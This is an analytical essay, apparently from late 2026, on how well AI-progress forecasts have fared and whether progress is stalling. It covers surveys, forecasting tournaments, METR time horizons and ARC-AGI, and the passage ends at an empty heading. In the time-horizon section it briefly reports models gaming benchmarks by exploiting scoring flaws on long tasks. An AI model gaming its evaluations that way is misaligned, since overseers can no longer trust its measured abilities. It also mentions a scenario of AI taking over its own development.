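Sceptics joke that human-level AI has been twenty years away since the 1950s. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found some support for the joke in 2012, when they analysed a collection of predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years from the time they were writing, and experts' predictions were much like everyone else's.

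The collection is a weak basis for a general rule, though. In a version with 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of one circle influence each other, so these 45 or so forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. People who volunteer a date may also be unusual. In Michie's 1972 survey, nearly three-quarters of computer scientists expected to wait more than 20 years.

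A better test is to ask similar people the same question at different times. If they always answer "twenty years", the date they expect slips by a year every year. If they have a particular date in mind and learn nothing new, the date stays the same. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which asks published AI researchers when machines will reach milestones such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Over those six years, the expected dates of 32 milestones slipped by a median of three years, halfway between the two patterns. The expected dates for some of the hardest milestones moved earlier. For example, the date by which researchers expected machines to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals moved from 2066 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in the 2022 survey.

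Forecasters who predict the same wait year after year are not necessarily wrong. Suppose a breakthrough has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, whatever happened before. The chance that it has not arrived after 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. A well-informed forecaster would therefore give a median wait of about twenty years, and would repeat that forecast every year until the breakthrough arrived.

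### The Brier score

The usual way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each yes-or-no question, p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

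Suppose 3 out of 10 events happen. Ann gives all ten a 30% chance. Her penalty is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 for each of the three that happen and 0.09 for each of the other seven, for an average of 0.21. Ben gives 60% to five events, including the three that happen, and 10% to the other five. His average penalty is (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 + 5 × 0.01) ÷ 10, or 0.125.

Ann is perfectly calibrated, since she said 30% and 30% of the events happened, but she didn't distinguish between them. Ben did, by giving higher probabilities to the events that occurred than to those that didn't, a skill called resolution. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists calibration and resolution as the score's two main components.

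Forecasters can expect a worse score if they exaggerate their confidence. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain. But scores on different questions are hard to compare. As Muehlhauser notes, people who forecast the weather may score better than people who forecast rare disasters just because weather is easier to predict. Researchers therefore compare forecasters on the same questions, or compare their scores with that of a simple rule such as "nothing will change".

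### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

When Alexander graded the ESPAI milestones in 2023, the researchers surveyed in 2016 looked unbiased, because six milestones came earlier than they had expected and six came later. For the researchers surveyed in 2022, nine milestones came earlier than expected and none came later, which made their forecasts look far too cautious.

The second count is partly unfair because the earliest date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet be late in 2023. However, the researchers had given eight of the nine early milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving by the time they did. A well-calibrated group should have had at most about three such surprises among 32 milestones. Some of the error was about what AI could already do, since a program had beaten poker champions in 2019 but the researchers in 2022 expected that milestone in 2027. They expected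 five others to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT reached them three months after the survey.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023) graded the forecasts for those questions in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The forecasts were not consistently too high or too low overall, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and research papers.

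The forecasts were not very good in either direction. About 70% did better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers, but their average margin over that baseline was only about a third of what Metaculus users usually achieve on such questions. Prieto also doubts that every question was about AI, since one set concerned a ranking of supercomputers, many of which mainly run scientific simulations.

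Superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, did even worse on benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a forecasting contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI systems scored far higher on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems, than most forecasters had thought likely. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

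A larger test began in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 had been settled when its organisers published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. These are the average probabilities each group had given to what AI systems actually achieved:

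| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the Olympiad forecasts were scored as answers to a single yes-or-no question, the superforecasters would get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

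The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

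Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of existential risk, so the results do not show whose fears about AI deserve more weight.

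### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the results.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
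| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the main national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

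Some respondents had an advantage because they answered the survey after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%. The respondents were also unusual in that most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. Many had assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold from a corrected starting point of about $6.4 billion.

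Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) ÷ 3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the largest error was underestimating how much models could help people without specialist training make dangerous weapons.

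People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that some researchers expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think benchmarks are weak evidence about human-level AI. One year of scores cannot settle that disagreement.

### Todd's comparison of October 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups, including his own. In August 2025 he had joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public.

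Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that only a quarter of superforecasters predicted 60% or more on the hard version of that test by 2030.

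METR's time horizons, which estimate how long a task models can complete, also rose faster than expected. Most forecasters thought the time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours still looked about right in October. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

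Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Anyone who read the company heads' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's own forecasts were not all cautious, and his median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

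Todd gives two reasons his forecasts were too low. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he set his estimates about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low percentages. Early in a benchmark's curve, scores tend to multiply, so a model that goes from 2% to 4% has made about as much progress as one that goes from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees only a gain of two percentage points will expect the next gain to be small too.

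Todd's comparison is limited because only five of his own formal forecasts had come due or been overtaken, and he scored them himself, along with the groups' forecasts. Three results were within his stated range and the other two were much higher. The groups' forecasts are better evidence because LEAP had recorded them in advance.

Some of the boldest forecasts were among the most accurate. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put actual progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. SWE-bench Verified scores were lower than predicted in mid-2025, at 74.5% instead of 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. By August 2026 the estimate of the overall pace was 70–90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,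 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). At 70%, a development that the scenario places 14 months after publication would take 20 months.

The forecasters graded themselves. But 2027 was the year they thought most likely, and their median was later, so they already expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario. More recently they underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. In November 2026 METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August the chance of this had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. METR's range for the total speed-up was wide, from 1.3-fold to threefold.

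### Famous open problems in mathematics

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the ESPAI survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, which had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks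 every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The researchers had expected a 30-year wait, but the proof came in less than two. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, a forecast that scores 0.86.

LEAP's forecasters had a longer deadline and an easier target. In August and September 2025, 277 experts gave the probability that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The top quartile gave 81% and the bottom quartile 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.49.

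A researcher whose median was 2054 could consistently have given a few per cent chance to success in the first two years, so the median does not show that researchers ruled it out. But ESPAI and LEAP asked their questions beforehand, so nobody picked this example with hindsight. Todd had assumed a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. That gap turned out to be small in mathematics. The result is weaker evidence about fields where computers cannot check the answer.

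### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known recent forecast that overestimated AI concerns radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still employ them, and Hinton has admitted that his prediction about their jobs was wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job* (Bolt, 2026). He was much closer to right about image recognition than about whether to keep training radiologists, because reading scans is only part of their job. They also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses.

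Self-driving cars also took longer than forecast. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he said that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford planned to have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. All three forecasts missed their dates. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, but still only in a few American cities.

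Executives' forecasts about AI agents and coding have also missed their dates. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four misses were Hinton's forecast, Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, a forecast by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would soon write 90% of code, and a suggestion by Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

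One success in five sounds much worse than Todd's verdict that company heads were slightly too optimistic, partly because the methods differ. The Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a month late as a failure, while Todd considers how late it was. The Ledger also selects "the loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average.

The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions, most of them for the following year, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. An analysis of the predictions made from 2018 to 2024, which counted each partial hit as half a hit, gave them 75% on what AI companies would do and 38% on investment and geopolitics. Many of the misses were right about the direction but too early. For example, the 2023 report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training one model, which happened, but more than a year later.

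Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Todd, who agreed with them, finds no large effect. This was an easy forecast, though, because national totals usually change slowly and a forecast of no change would have done just as well.

### How far to trust the record

People who write forecasting questions influence the results because they tend to choose benchmarks that current models fail but might soon pass. A test on which every model scores zero for a decade would make a dull question. Progress on the chosen benchmarks will therefore be faster than in AI research as a whole. Critics who collect executives' failed predictions introduce the opposite bias.

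Many of the results are also not independent. Better language models helped to produce all four AI results in the 2022 tournament, so the forecasters may have made one large error about language models rather than four separate ones. If the four results had been unrelated, the experts' probabilities would imply a 0.2% chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 0.003%. If the least likely result guaranteed the other three, those chances would be 8.6% and 2.3%. Much of Todd's evidence is linked in the same way, because the faster trend since 2024 raised scores in mathematics, programming and time horizons together.

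Short forecast periods also make these scores harder to interpret. Nearly all the scored forecasts cover a few years of rapid progress, so anyone who assumed a slower trend was bound to underestimate it. If progress had slowed in 2024, the cautious forecasts would have looked wise and *AI 2027* absurd. When deadlines are only a year or two away, a prediction that is right about what will happen but expects it too soon also counts as a miss.

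Overconfidence can be visible before the outcome is known. Carlini (2025), an AI security researcher, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. The ranges for one question, about programming contests, were so narrow and far apart that at least half had to miss the answer, whatever it turned out to be. People who expected AI to transform everything and people who expected it to fizzle out were both too sure.

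Despite these weaknesses, the errors follow a fairly consistent pattern. Since 2021, forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, with SWE-bench Verified a notable exception, while forecasts of when AI would replace people have often been too early. Wise similarly found that predictions made before 1940 were more accurate about new technologies than about their effects. A benchmark tests a defined task, but a job also includes tasks that nobody thought to test, and employers, regulators and customers have to accept AI doing the work.

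Customers spent far more on AI than even enthusiasts predicted, because a tool can be worth paying for long before it can do someone's whole job. Revenue is thus an exception to the pattern of fast progress in the laboratory and slow progress outside it. A forecaster who has learned from this record would add several years to a predicted date for replacing an occupation, but would not doubt a prediction about test scores or sales merely because it sounds like hype.

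## Measurements of whether AI progress is stalling

AI has mostly improved faster on benchmarks than forecasters expected, but a technology can beat forecasts for years and then stop improving. Since 2024 sceptics have argued that AI is close to stalling, because larger training runs were bringing smaller gains and GPT-5, a long-awaited model, disappointed its users. Others expect developers to run short of data, chips or power.

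### Larger training runs

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, a stage called pre-training. Enlarging this stage has always brought diminishing returns. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a model's prediction error was roughly proportional to C to the power −0.05, where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times as much computing power cuts the error by about 11%, and the next 11% takes ten times as much again. Nobody knew how long such small reductions would keep making models noticeably more useful.

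In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the gains from new AI models were shrinking. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of bigger models, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

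OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, its largest model so far. It solved 37% of the problems in an American mathematics contest, while o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, solved 87%. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers less than five months after releasing it.

The smaller model did better because OpenAI had added much more reinforcement learning, a different kind of training in which a model attempts many problems and the process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way learn to reason at length before answering. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines, the older GPT-4o had scored 5%. In December 2024, a month after the gloomy reports, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%.

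The reports were largely right about pre-training at the time but wrong about AI as a whole, much as Dreyfus had been right in 1965 about one family of methods. They may have been premature even about pre-training. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of its lead developers, credited better pre-training for part of the improvement and saw "no walls in sight", though he had an interest in saying so.

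### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Many users found it little better than its predecessors, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Some users missed the manner of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed but soon restored for paying customers. A fault on the first day sent many questions to a weaker version of GPT-5.

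*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's measurements, which showed a modest gain. GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best model. At an 80% success rate, the task length rose only from 20 to 25 minutes. One reader replied that an eightfold increase by the end of the year, which one of the forecasts in *AI 2027* required, now looked out of reach.

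The reader was right about that forecast, but progress did not stall. The 80% figure reached three hours in April 2026, about seven times GPT-5's level eight months earlier. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, had already calculated that the length of task models could complete was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt saw somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps. By January 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, as an inflection point when many harder coding problems suddenly became solvable.

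GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether bigger training runs still produced better models. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-5 took less computing power than training GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model.

Some researchers make a more basic objection, that language models are the wrong kind of system. In its 2026 coverage of GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported that a growing number saw them as a dead end and wanted new architectures. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November makes it hard to argue that language models are about to stall in mathematics, but it leaves open whether they can match people at work where answers are harder to check.

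### Data, chips and power

One argument that progress will stall is that the internet contains only so much text. *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning has eased this limit, because a model can generate its own attempts at a problem and learn from them. But it needs problems whose answers a computer can check, and good tests of this kind are now scarce, especially in fields where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

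In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI judged that by 2030 a developer could probably do a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints. So far these constraints have made computing scarce and expensive but have not stopped its growth. Developers have also found ways to use less computing power. The Government Office for Science points to the Chinese firm DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a system trained at a fraction of the cost of Western competitors' systems.

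A tighter limit on inputs would probably slow AI progress before stopping it. Suppose that progress depended only on computing power, and that growth in computing power fell from fourfold to twofold a year. Computing power would then double once a year instead of twice, so an ability that had been doubling every four months would double every eight.

A more specific argument for a slowdown is that developers can't keep shifting computing power to reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by moving resources from elsewhere. Once the share reaches half, further growth has to come almost entirely from buying more chips. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 figures, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's figures for November 2026 show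 no such slowdown yet, but the prediction extends through 2027.

### How METR measures time horizons

The tasks behind METR's time horizons come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the curve as logistic. With task length on a logarithmic scale, it can be written as:

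chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2.

The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate because the curve is shallow. GPT-5's two published horizons, 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, imply a β of about 0.8. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, but this is only an illustration. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A programmer who checks the work and can try again may be happy with 50%, while a company that wants to leave a system unattended needs something much closer to 99%.

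A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling times

The doubling time follows from the ratio of two horizons, such as the 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026 that the Government Office for Science cites:

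doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

An increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is a factor of 180, or about 7.5 doublings. Over 23 months, that is one doubling every 3.1 months.

METR's own trend for 2019 to 2025 was much slower, doubling about every seven months. At that rate, 4 minutes in March 2024 would have become 39 minutes by February 2026. But any calculation from two points depends heavily on which two are chosen, as the best-known models show.

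| Start | End | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (5 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (12 hours) | 4.9 |
| Best model, March 2024 (4 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (12 hours) | 3.1 |
| o3, April 2025 (1 hour 32 minutes) | GPT-5, August 2025 (2 hours 17 minutes) | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (2 hours 17 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (12 hours) | 2.5 |
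| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (5 hours) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (12 hours) | 2.0 |

The figure for GPT-4 comes from METR's original estimates in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which used a slightly different set of tasks. Someone could have picked the third row to show a slowdown in August 2025, or the last row to show an explosion six months later. The British office's starting point came after a year with almost no improvement, which makes the growth since then look steeper.

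Fitting a line through all the models in a period reduces this problem. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and finds that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

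The latest time horizons are much less certain than the earlier ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling time since March 2024 is 3.6 months at the low end of that range and 2.3 months at the high end. In January METR (2026) said that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on long tasks, typically because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring. If a model appears to succeed half the time and 16% of those successes are false, its real success rate is 42%.

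Many of these errors affect the horizon more than its growth. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about the human times. The horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The trend could still be different if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but this has not been tested.

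Each doubling of the time a task takes a person also need not make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 4 minutes to 30, which accounts for nearly 3 of the 7.5 doublings since March 2024. This weakens the case for a dramatic speed-up, but it does not explain the growth since GPT-5, which was all above 30 minutes.

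### ARC-AGI and combined scores

The creators of ARC-AGI respond to rising scores by making harder tests. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3% in May 2025. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026 (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

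ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive worlds with no instructions, so a player has to discover the goal and the controls. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every world, but the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had earlier raised GPT-5.6's score by changing two settings, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and compressed its notes when they grew too long. What looks like a model's limit can therefore be a limit of the software around it, and some apparent progress comes from fixing that software.

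A single famous test can also mislead because developers work hard to pass it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index reduces this risk by combining dozens of benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (2025) found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason.

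Progress may have sped up again since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress there has doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, when it was already fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR did not run a controlled experiment, so outsiders have to take much of this finding on trust.

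Saying that AI is improving "twice as fast" also means less than it seems to. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale like Celsius, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. A five-point gain on a benchmark removes a tenth of the errors if it starts from 50%, but half of them if it starts from 90%. Lewis concludes that claims of exponential improvement and claims that progress has hit a wall both need a scale that does not exist. Rankings are safer to rely on, because if new models keep beating old ones on many different tests, progress has not stopped, even if nobody can say exactly how fast it is.

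### Uneven performance

AI's abilities differ greatly between kinds of work, even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers handed to AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

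These averages combine very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The averages therefore depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers delegated equal numbers of these two kinds of task, agents would succeed at 52% overall. If three-quarters were monitoring tasks, agents would succeed at about 66% without having improved. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the reported gain may have come from better delegation.

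OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement. In interviews, they said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

METR found a similar weakness. In its November update, it asked models to design new tests of AI for its staff to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", up from a year earlier, when all models were "clearly below" it.

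*TASTE* (2026), a study of research taste by Baig, Joren and Benton, found an even larger gap. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. In November Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance in the same month that it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

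With 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so the test cannot show that the newer models are worse than the older one. The gap between models and people is less likely to be due to chance. The scores showed no sign of the rapid improvement seen in mathematics and coding.

### Benchmarks and real work

Benchmarks tend to test the kind of work at which AI is improving fastest. Tests and reinforcement learning both need answers that are easy to grade consistently, so the easiest abilities to measure are also the easiest to train. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that change. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

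Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmark and real-world performance with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the models' time horizon on employees' real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam inferred horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, from the same models' benchmark scores. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

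The true gap may be smaller. METR times people who are new to a project and take longer than a company's own staff, which lengthens its horizons. Some real tasks may also be impossible as specified. If a tenth of them are, an agent that completes 88% of the others will still fall short of 80% overall. Naam's comparison also depends on converting a general index of benchmark scores into time horizons that METR did not measure directly. Even so, a gap of more than 30-fold is a strong reason not to equate a one-week horizon with a week of an employee's work, which METR itself warns against.

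Benchmarks can also make progress appear to stall, because once models solve nearly everything in a test, their scores stop rising however much the models improve. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had published no horizon for several new models. In April, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

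### Signs of a real stall

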